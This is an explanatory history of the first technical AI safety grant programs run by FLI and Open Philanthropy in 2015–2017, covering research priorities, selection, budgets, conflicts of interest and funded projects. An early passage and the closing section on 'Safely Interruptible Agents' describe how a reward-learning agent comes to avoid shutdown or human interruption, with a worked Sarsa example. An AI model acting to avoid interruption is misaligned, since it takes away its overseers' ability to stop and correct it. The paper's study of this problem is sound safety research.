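# The first grant programs for technical AI safety research, 2015–2017

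## Who worked on AI safety before 2015, and how research grants work

Technical AI safety research is work in computer science and mathematics on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend and fail safely. It does not include research on the law, ethics or economics of AI, though the same donors have often funded both. Before 2015, only a handful of people worked on technical AI safety full time. In January 2015, the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. On 1 July, FLI named 37 projects it planned to fund. Open Philanthropy, a larger grantmaker, added $1,186,000 to that round, and by the end of 2017 it had made much bigger grants of its own.

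### What technical AI safety meant in early 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) listed the problems that researchers then had in mind. The list first circulated in January 2015, alongside an open letter. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. The paper groups the computer science problems under four headings, one for each way a system can fail to behave as its makers want.

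Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that everything else on a computer runs on). Its developers checked it mathematically against a specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. AI systems are harder to verify than kernels because their designers only partly know the environment, and because a system that learns keeps changing after it is designed.

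Validity concerns whether the designers proved the right thing. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ", so a verified system can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what anyone wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Its ψ is wrong because the designers should have asked for a clean floor. The designers can't find this mistake by proof, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

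Security means preventing outsiders from deliberately manipulating a system. One example is SAFE, a program of the US military research agency DARPA to design hardware and software together to prevent flaws like the one behind the Heartbleed bug. Control means that people can step in once a system is running, as when a driver has to take over from a self-driving car.

The document then covers the same four headings for the long term, in case AI comes to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification would have to cover systems that rewrite themselves. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to confirm that another of similar strength is reliable without becoming inconsistent. Validity becomes value alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want, including wants they have not written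 down. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behavior. Security might require "containers" to hold a system whose behavior nobody yet trusts. Control is a problem because a system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would leave the task unfinished.

Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, and that a non-negligible chance justifies a modest investment, much as it justifies insuring a house against fire. They did not claim that such systems were near. Their argument is a reasonable case for spending something, but it doesn't help a donor decide how much.

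### Who was doing the work

Anyone counting safety researchers in 2014 had to decide whether people who verified kernels belonged in the total. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) leaves them out and includes only organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the danger that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity or its prospects. On that count two bodies did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. (For 2025, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical safety staff alone at the equivalent of 620 full-time people.)

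One of the two was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It took in $1,237,557 in 2014, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). MIRI relied heavily on mathematical logic and formal philosophy and paid little attention to deep learning, the method behind most of the progress in AI at the time. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. FHI had a budget of about $1 million, but this also covered work on other threats to humanity, and its AI work was mostly on long-run strategy. AI Impacts splits the 2014 work about evenly between strategy and technical research, so technical research probably cost about $1 million that year, most of it at MIRI.

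Two newer bodies, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, had hardly started. Individual academics had also worked on safety. Tom Dietterich at Oregon State University was working on machines with a model of their own competence, which could recognize and avoid situations too complex for them. Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni at the University of Washington had looked into implementing something like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and found it very hard for a machine to decide whether an action would directly or indirectly injure a human. The profession's main collective effort was a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09. Dietterich, who sat on the panel, recalled that it was interesting but produced few concrete results.

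### Why agencies and companies paid for so little

Dietterich's recollection comes from *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), one of several interviews that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, held to find out why computer scientists had not engaged with arguments about AI risk. He thought that his colleagues saw safety as a legitimate subject but that funding agencies tended to prefer work on basic capabilities.

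Russell had gone further two months earlier, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that people in the field still associated long-term risk with science fiction, and that some experts took any mention of it as a technophobic attack on their life's work. Working on it also took time away from projects with nearer results. But the main obstacle, in his view, was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the question rigorously. Until one existed, he thought funding from DARPA or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, was "conceivable but unlikely". Companies had a financial reason not to fund the work, because a marginal improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to the firm that made it, while research on the failures of machines that did not yet exist offered no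 such return.

These are the impressions of two professors who wanted more such research, and neither had figures on how many safety proposals the agencies had turned down. The agencies did fund related work. DARPA paid for high-assurance software, the US Air Force had begun a program on testing and verifying autonomous systems, and the military had funded research on machines that act alone but consult a human operator about difficult decisions. Safety research on learning systems in general was short of money, especially research on systems more capable than any in existence.

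Russell proposed taking about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to work out a framework. He expected the framework and the first useful results to take a few years, after which the government might pay for a full program. Dietterich put more weight on funding and expected research grants to draw academics in. The gathering that took place was larger than Russell had imagined, and a private donor came forward within days of it.

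### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million

Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded FLI in 2014. From 2 to 5 January 2015 they held a conference in San Juan. Tallinn paid for most of it, and no journalists were present. The program in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes sessions on economics, law and when human-level AI might arrive. In a fourth session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Musk spoke about the possibility of AI systems improving themselves very rapidly. Bostrom and Tallinn also spoke in that session. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped organize the conference.

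The meeting produced the priorities document and the open letter, which called for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) records 79 conference participants and 8,600 signatures on the letter. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning.

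Musk announced the donation on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money to research on keeping AI beneficial for humanity. CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers, reported that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI set aside about $6 million for a first competition and kept $4 million for later.

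The signatories may not have said quite what Musk heard. The letter's wording is mild, and few engineers would oppose making systems robust. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI, but argued that the letter was grounds for concern either way, because the experts were either worried about the problem or had not looked at it closely. Since that argument holds whatever the signatories believed, it is not much evidence of their views. The letter is better evidence that the subject had become respectable, which was the first thing Russell had found lacking.

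Open Philanthropy also had people at the conference. In 2015 it was a joint project of GiveWell, whose staff looked for promising causes, and Good Ventures, which supplied the money. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partners had adopted the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, but *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* still calls the arrangement "kind of a confusing entity". Open Philanthropy has since become a separate organization and is now called Coefficient Giving.

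### How a research grant works

A grant competition opens with a request for proposals (RFP), in which the funder publicly states what it will pay for and how it will judge applications. Researchers reply with a plan of work and a budget. Many funders, including FLI, ask for a short version first so that most unsuccessful applicants do not have to write a long one. In the next stage, peer review, the funder sends each proposal in confidence to experts on its subject, and a panel uses their reports to rank the proposals. A new subject has few such experts, and Dietterich had warned GiveWell that safety proposals might be hard to evaluate. FLI's reviewers were experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors.

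Each project is led by a principal investigator, the researcher responsible for it. The money normally goes to the investigator's university, which keeps a share, known as overhead, for general costs such as buildings and administration. FLI capped overhead at 15%. At that rate, a university would keep $30,000 of a $200,000 grant, leaving the project $170,000 to spend mainly on the salaries of students and junior researchers.

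Funders usually pay in yearly instalments and ask for a progress report before releasing the next one. Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned applicants that renewal was not automatic and that a committee might cut some grants and enlarge others. Musk's gift also required FLI to pay out the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward to fund. If FLI gave $200,000 of the first year's money to a one-year project and the other $1.8 million to projects that needed the same sum every year, $200,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years unless FLI found new projects. Open Philanthropy used part of its own contribution to pay for shorter projects that did not fit the rule.

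### Field-building and counterfactual impact

Field-building is spending meant to increase the number, standing and cooperation of people working on a subject, beyond the results of any one project. A field-building grant can succeed even if the research it funds is of no use, for example if it supports a doctoral student who writes a forgettable thesis on AI safety but stays in the field for twenty years. Open Philanthropy valued the 2015 round partly for this reason, since it was the first formal call for proposals in the field, and worried that rejecting talented applicants might put them off the subject for good.

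Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives ten projects $100,000 each, and each produces one useful result. If four of the projects would have found the money elsewhere, the donor's counterfactual impact is six results, at about $167,000 each. The money for the other four is not entirely wasted, because whoever would have funded them can spend that $400,000 on something else. If the ten grants also bring in five students who would otherwise have chosen another subject, those students count too, even if all ten results turn out to be worthless.

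In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Open Philanthropy had different views on whether grant winners would have found money elsewhere. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) said that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the NSF, DARPA or a corporate laboratory, so almost none of the program's impact would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found other funding, but doubted that most would. Its view deserves more weight because its staff had read the applications, while FLI was describing the proposals it hoped to receive. A firmer answer would require checking how many of the roughly 260 applicants FLI turned down did the research anyway, but their proposals are not public.

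## How FLI chose 37 projects from about 300 applications

FLI opened its competition on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk announced the donation, and named the winners on 1 July. In that time it wrote the rules, recruited reviewers, received about 300 applications and turned down roughly seven in eight. Most of what outsiders know about how well FLI chose comes from Open Philanthropy, which followed the competition from its announcement and later paid for part of it.

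### What FLI asked for

FLI offered two kinds of grant. Project grants, of about $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small group of researchers for up to three years. Center grants, of about $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a center to study AI policy, including by forecasting how AI might develop under different policies. Almost anyone could apply. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants, FLI explained that a principal investigator needed no academic credentials, although reviewers would consider qualifications. Independent researchers needed an institution to handle the money only if they reached the second stage.

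Every proposal had to be "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its current abilities. This included work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be first steps toward solving long-term ones, a description that fits a good deal of ordinary computer science.

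FLI knew that this left room for abuse. It warned applicants against "fishing for money", which meant recasting an existing research program to suit the call. It said it would reject such proposals and would not renew any it had funded by mistake. Finalists also had to explain how the project fitted into their present research and list all their other funding, which gave reviewers information to check. The rule was still hard to enforce, because researchers who move into safety will usually start from familiar methods. Open Philanthropy later became more worried about this kind of relabeling.

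To be "impactful", a proposal had to promise a large expected benefit per dollar. The Future of Life Institute listed eight factors for reviewers to consider:

1. intellectual merit, rigor and originality;
2. the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of success;
3. the chance of opening up new lines of research;
4. whether the team could do the work in the time;
5. the qualifications of the investigator and team for the topic;
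6. the part the grant might play in someone's career;
7. cost effectiveness, with tight budgets encouraged;
8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public.

The list had no weights, so reviewers had to decide how much each factor should count. The second factor is an expected value. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 points scores 10, and so does a project with a 50% chance of a result worth 20 points. Reviewers who followed this rule would not mark down a project just because it was unlikely to succeed. Because FLI wanted impact per dollar, they would also have to divide the score by the cost, so a $400,000 project would need twice the score of a $200,000 one to rank equally. The third and sixth factors allowed reviewers to favor a project for its effect on the field, even if they had doubts about its results.

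FLI expected about 50% of its $6 million budget ($3 million) to go to computer science, 20% ($1.2 million) to policy, 15% ($900,000) to law, ethics and economics, and 15% ($900,000) to education, but it did not fix these shares in advance. It therefore expected only about half of the first round to pay for technical safety research, although Musk's gift is often remembered as money for that purpose.

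### From about 300 applications to about 75

Applicants had 38 days to submit a first proposal, and some heard of the competition late. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard forwarded FLI's email to an online group on 6 February, just over three weeks before the 1 March deadline (Hibbard 2015, *Request for proposals*). For this first stage, FLI asked only for a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a center), a budget description of up to 200 words, and the investigator's CV. It did not require earlier publications on the topic, because it wanted to encourage people to enter the area.

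One applicant, Kaj Sotala, wrote about this stage in the comments on *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He said he had several possible proposals but was unsure of his ability to do rigorous technical work. He thought he might apply anyway and decide later, since the first stage committed him to nothing. He submitted a plan to study how AI systems might learn concepts, reached the second stage, and eventually won $20,000.

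Applicants asked for far more than the $6 million budget. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and the Future of Life Institute later put the total at $105 million. The average request was therefore about $350,000, and the budget would have covered only 17 of that size. GiveWell cited the number of applications as one reason to think that useful research was possible, since very few people with expertise in machine learning had previously worked on risks from AI. The number may overstate interest in the subject, because academics depend on grants and a new funder with $6 million would attract applications on most subjects. It does show that many researchers were willing to put their names to a proposal on AI safety.

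FLI planned to screen the short proposals in about three weeks. Its annual report counts 16 grant reviewers. If all of them took part at this stage and each proposal had two readers, each reviewer would have read nearly 40 proposals. By 30 March, FLI had invited about 75 applicants, roughly the strongest quarter, to submit full proposals by 17 May. An investigator could submit several short proposals but only one full proposal.

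### The panel and the payments

A full proposal could be up to 15 pages long, or 20 for a center, plus a detailed budget, CVs for the senior staff and three suggested referees. After confidential outside review, a panel of scientists met in late June to rank the proposals and adjust budgets where necessary. FLI had a little over five weeks after the deadline to complete the process. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, called the review "grueling". The panel selected 37 projects, about half of those FLI had invited to the second stage.

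FLI announced its recommendations on 1 July, but the grants came through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally controls the money and makes the grants, while the donor or an adviser recommends where they should go. FLI organized the peer review and advised the fund, which then dealt with the universities' grants offices. This arrangement suited FLI, which was run by volunteers and had no grants office.

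The fund spent July and August running checks. Foreign institutions, for example, had to prove that they were equivalent to a US non-profit. Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016) gives 1 September 2015 as the date of the first payments, 31 August 2016 as the end of one-year grants and 31 August 2018 as the end of longer ones. Formally, even a three-year project was funded through a series of one-year grants. Some researchers found that this made it harder to plan hires and get university approval for them.

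### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Its main aim was field-building, so it wanted FLI to fund the strong proposals, and it wanted the academics who took part to feel that applying had been worth their time. Open Philanthropy later said it also had a tactical reason, as it had hoped FLI would give a potential funder a larger part in the process than FLI would otherwise have had reason to.

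Howie Lempel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that a budget of $6 million would force FLI to reject several promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the panel meeting in late June, Open Philanthropy's representatives focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much it gave. It settled on $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

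Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded these additional projects without its grant. Musk's donation was the only other source of money, and FLI had set the total budget at about $6 million from the start. Open Philanthropy offered the grant only after concluding that the budget probably would not grow late in the process.

Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Divided among eight projects, its $1,186,000 is about $148,000 each, close to the average for the 32 project grants on FLI's list. But Open Philanthropy also thought that FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants. The contribution therefore fairly clearly increased the amount of research, though it is harder to tell which projects would have gone unfunded without it.

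### Spending exactly $2 million a year

Open Philanthropy's money also eased a problem with Musk's rule of $2 million a year, which left some of the later years' money unassigned whenever a short project won a grant.

Suppose the panel's favorites are three-year projects costing a total of $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing a total of $500,000. They use up the first year's $2 million. In each of the next two years, FLI pays only for the three-year projects, so it commits $5 million in total and has $1 million left over. In general, each dollar given to a one-year project leaves two dollars uncommitted, and each dollar a year given to a two-year project leaves one. FLI's rules allowed it to use the leftover money to enlarge other grants at their yearly renewal, but it could not have promised that money to anyone in July 2015.

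FLI could get around this by asking the one-year projects to spread their $500,000 over three years, at about $167,000 a year. This would free $333,000 in the first year, which, together with the money left over in the later years, would let FLI fund another $1 million of three-year projects. Alternatively, Open Philanthropy could pay for the one-year projects, leaving all of Musk's money for three-year ones.

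| Arrangement (millions of dollars) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money pays for the one-year projects | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| One-year projects spread over three years, with new projects added | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Open Philanthropy pays for the one-year projects | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

In this example, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy adds $1.5 million to the total compared with the first arrangement, if there are enough good three-year proposals to fill the gap. The real gain was probably smaller, because FLI used both methods. Lempel helped rework the budgets of some grants, and Open Philanthropy later thought that about ten projects would have been less valuable without his help. Many of the applicants who were asked to stretch a one- or two-year budget agreed.

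### Dario Amodei's part in the selection

Amodei also joined the review panel. Toward the end of the first stage he argued for 11 proposals to go forward, and FLI invited 10 of them. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those 10 would have failed at that stage without his support. Four of the 10 won grants, and the panel rejected four. The other two were either rejected too or had already withdrawn.

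Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably helped. About half of all finalists won grants, so four in ten is a little low, but it is respectable for proposals that had nearly been eliminated in the first round. Amodei seems to have attended the panel's later meetings too and could have argued for the same proposals again, which makes the evidence weaker.

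If Open Philanthropy's impression is right, about one in nine of the winning projects passed the first stage because a single reader spoke up for them. With 300 short proposals and so few experts on the subject, other good proposals may have been rejected for lack of such a reader.

### Short deadlines and small budgets

Open Philanthropy recorded several complaints about how FLI ran the competition. Some applicants were unsure what kinds of research were eligible, which was perhaps unavoidable for such a new subject. Others did not know when or whether to negotiate with their universities over the 15% cap on overhead. Open Philanthropy's advisers also heard concerns about who sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy thought FLI could have avoided some of the trouble with more planning, a longer schedule and advice from people who had run competitions in AI before. It decided that in future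 it would ask researchers in the field to comment on the application process and on messages to applicants before sending them.

FLI's advice on budgets was probably the most damaging message. With about 75 finalists competing for $6 million, FLI expected reviewers to prefer many small grants to a few large ones. Its email told finalists that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and that a $100,000 project had a better chance still. It wrote, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". GiveWell summarizes this as advice that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which is slightly stronger than what the email said.

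FLI had two arguments in defense of its small grants. One was that low overhead left researchers with more of the money. If a university keeps 15% of a $250,000 grant, the researchers have $212,500 to spend. At a university that keeps a third of a federal grant, they would need about $319,000 from the government to have the same amount. The other was that a small grant could lead to a larger one later. FLI still had $4 million of Musk's donation in reserve. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) says FLI planned to spend this on the areas that emerged as most promising.

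The grants were small for the effort of applying. Applicants had about seven weeks to write a proposal of up to 15 pages. After overhead, $100,000 over three years leaves about $28,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy estimated that one graduate student cost more than $60,000. Of the 32 project grants on FLI's list, ten were below the nominal minimum of $100,000, and the largest was $342,727, compared with a nominal maximum of $500,000.

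Several finalists told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. The ones it spoke to stayed in, but others withdrew, including some from leading institutions whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong. It suspected that the pressure on budgets had contributed, but never had the chance to ask them. This is plausible, since well-funded laboratories have the least reason to complete a long application for a small grant. If it is correct, FLI's advice tended to drive away the established researchers whose involvement would have most improved the field's standing.

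The two funders also sometimes had difficulty working together. As Open Philanthropy's partner in choosing projects, FLI had reason to be frank about their weaknesses, but it was also asking Open Philanthropy for money and so had reason to present them in the best light. Before the second stage, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found them strong overall, but significantly fewer were very strong than the estimate had implied. Open Philanthropy could check this because FLI shared all the proposals and the panel's written reports. The two also misunderstood each other about the timing of the press release, and Open Philanthropy took the blame for the misunderstanding.

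### The thin showing of deep learning

Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only one of the 37 titles mentions a deep network, "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", a project led by Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Other teams may have used neural networks without saying so in their titles. But the most capable systems built since then have depended on deep learning, so the grants were poorly matched to the systems that safety researchers later had to deal with.

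Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might be part of the explanation. FLI's rules may also have contributed. Grants could cover a modest allowance for computers, but not the expensive equipment or computing facilities that large experiments with neural networks require. Much of the leading work was also happening at companies such as Google and Facebook, while FLI funded universities and other non-profits.

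The supply of people was probably a bigger constraint, since hardly anyone with a strong background in machine learning was working on long-term safety. The research priorities document, the basis for the call, also drew heavily on older areas of computer science such as formal verification. FLI could fund only what researchers proposed, and the number of deep-learning proposals it received and rejected is not public.

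Open Philanthropy did not regard the gap as a serious failure. It thought nobody could yet say with confidence which research would matter, and hoped the round would back a wide range of approaches. It was pleased to find winning projects on several topics it considered promising, including AI systems that can explain their decisions, recognize unfamiliar situations or judge how uncertain they are. These topics all apply to deep networks as well as other methods.

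### Ties between the funders and the applicants

In 2015 the people who gave money for AI safety and the people who asked for it often knew each other. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. GiveWell published a list of the connections on Open Philanthropy's side:

- Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to contribute, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition.
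- Five applicants were or had been associated with FHI, where Beckstead had worked and was still a research associate.
- MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director, Luke Muehlhauser, worked for GiveWell, and its current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity on whose board Beckstead sat, also submitted two.
- One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

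Several winners had ties to FLI or to the people running the competition. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists both Musk and Nick Bostrom as members of FLI's scientific advisory board in January 2015. Bostrom later won the only center grant, which at $1.5 million was by far the largest in the round. Dewey, who was helping to run the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, FHI. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reports that Francesca Rossi, an Italian computer scientist, joined the advisory board that same month. She won one of the larger project grants. The largest project grant went to Stuart Russell, who had written the research priorities document with Dewey and Tegmark.

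These winners would have been strong candidates in any competition on the subject. Russell and Bostrom were already among its best-known authors, and Rossi was president of the main international AI conference. Excluding everyone with a connection would have removed most of the people who had thought about the problem. As a safeguard, reviewers and staff usually step aside when a friend's or colleague's proposal comes up. Neither FLI's annual report nor GiveWell's write-up records whether anyone did so for these grants.

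According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still have to report relationships internally before it approves a grant. The list for the 2015 round is missing from the write-up on Open Philanthropy's site, but GiveWell's copy still includes it.

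Despite its complaints, Open Philanthropy was "very pleased" with the panel's decisions. It thought the panel was strong and had consistently chosen proposals for their quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or the existing safety groups. It described FLI's failings as minor compared with what FLI had achieved in six months. Open Philanthropy was a co-funder with friends among the applicants, and FLI's staff reviewed its text before publication. But it had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, which almost nobody else outside FLI had, and it published its criticisms alongside the praise. It was probably right that the panel chose well from the proposals in front of it, but that is little evidence about the strong applicants who withdrew before the panel met.

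## The 37 grants, and what the policy, forecasting and training money produced

The panel recommended 37 grants totaling $6,704,830, according to the table in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*. The 32 project grants made up $4,756,023 of this. They ranged from $20,000 to $342,727, with a median of about $130,000. Another $1,500,000 went to one policy center and $448,807 to four conferences and training programs.

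FLI has given other totals. Its July 2015 press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives about $7 million. Its annual report gives both $7 million and $7.1 million, and its web page on the program, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI does not explain the differences. Musk's planned $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to about $7.2 million, so the higher figures may describe the money available. The table lists recommendations that FLI made before the final checks and yearly renewals. If some teams received less than the table shows, that could account for the $6.5 million.

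### How the money was divided

FLI did not publish totals by field. The table below sorts the grants by what each team proposed to do.

| Field | Grants | Amount | Share | Share FLI expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24 | $4,006,883 | 60% | 50% |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% | 20% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 4 | $455,210 | 7% | 15% |
| Education and meetings | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | 15% |

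(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Some grants could go in more than one row. Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld wanted to build ethical rules into software, and Michael Wellman studied the danger that trading algorithms pose to financial markets. Moving their four grants, worth $875,000, to law, ethics and economics would raise that row to 20% and cut computer science to 47%. Either way, education received less than half the share FLI had expected. Policy received more than expected only because of the grant to Nick Bostrom's center, since the other four grants in that row total $293,930.

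The computer science grants averaged about $1.3 million a year over three years. Spending on technical safety research was roughly $1 million in 2014, so the grants more than doubled it if all 24 projects count as safety research. That assumption is generous, because the 2014 figure covers only organizations concerned with superintelligence.

Eleven of the 24 grants accounted for a little over half of the computer science money. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano worked on learning what people want. Benja Fallenstein, Ramana Kumar and Bas Steunebrink studied agents that reason about and change themselves. Percy Liang, Tom Dietterich, Brian Ziebart, Stefano Ermon and André Platzer worked on detecting failures or proving software correct.

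The other 13 covered various topics. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted robots to explain their decisions, and her team soon published papers on a mobile robot that narrates its journeys through a building. Benjamin Rubinstein in Melbourne planned tools for measuring how easily an attacker can fool a learning system. David Parkes at Harvard studied groups of AI systems with different owners. He applied mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties do what the designer wants. Seth Herd in Colorado simulated a motivational system like the brain's to see whether its goals drift as it learns. Weld, who had earlier tried to implement Asimov's laws, returned to the problem of getting planning software to recognize harmful side effects.

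### The strategy center at Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was 22% of the round. It paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which FHI ran with CSER in Cambridge. The applicants argued that safety strategies might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start long before AI surpassed people in most fields. They wrote that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technology was in use. In the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom predicted that Oxford would now form the world's largest group working on the subject.

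The grant was large for its recipients. It gave the center $500,000 a year to share between the two universities, and FHI's whole budget had recently been about $1 million a year. Sandberg, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the round. That figure appears to include Cambridge's part of the center grant and the separate grants to Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

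*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) credits the center with three papers in its first year. Bostrom wrote about the strategic consequences of openness in AI development, including its effect on races between developers. Toby Ord drafted a study of the atomic bomb project and its lessons for AI, covering information security and competition between states. The third was a technical paper on interrupting learning machines.

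The center also hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher, and he began a game-theoretic model of openness in AI. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May for a week-long workshop on controlling AI. At a four-day policy workshop with CSER, participants looked for weaknesses in their own research plans and, in a session with Open Philanthropy, drew up ideas for large donors.

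### "Safely Interruptible Agents"

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI asked how people can repeatedly interrupt a machine that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets nothing. The average reward for working outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner only meant to keep it out of the rain and still wants the boxes brought in.

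Orseau and Armstrong's first step was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. When someone presses the button, the agent switches to a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still. After a history h, an interruptible agent takes action a with probability

θ · I(h) · σ(a|h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a|h)

Here π is the agent's ordinary policy and σ is the interruption policy. I(h), a number from 0 to 1, indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits the chance that the interruption takes effect. If θ were 1 from the start, an agent that people always stopped in a certain place would never learn what it could do there, so θ starts lower and rises toward 1. The agent is safely interruptible if π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

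Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step, each algorithm moves its old estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

The reward just received is r, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If someone interrupts the agent in the next state, its next action is forced. Sarsa uses the value of that forced action, so it lowers its estimate of the step that led there. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whatever the agent was forced to do, so interruptions do not bias its estimates.

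Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa is not safely interruptible with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 a step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it earns 1 again unless people interrupt it, in which case it gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, while staying in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning continues to value moving at 2.

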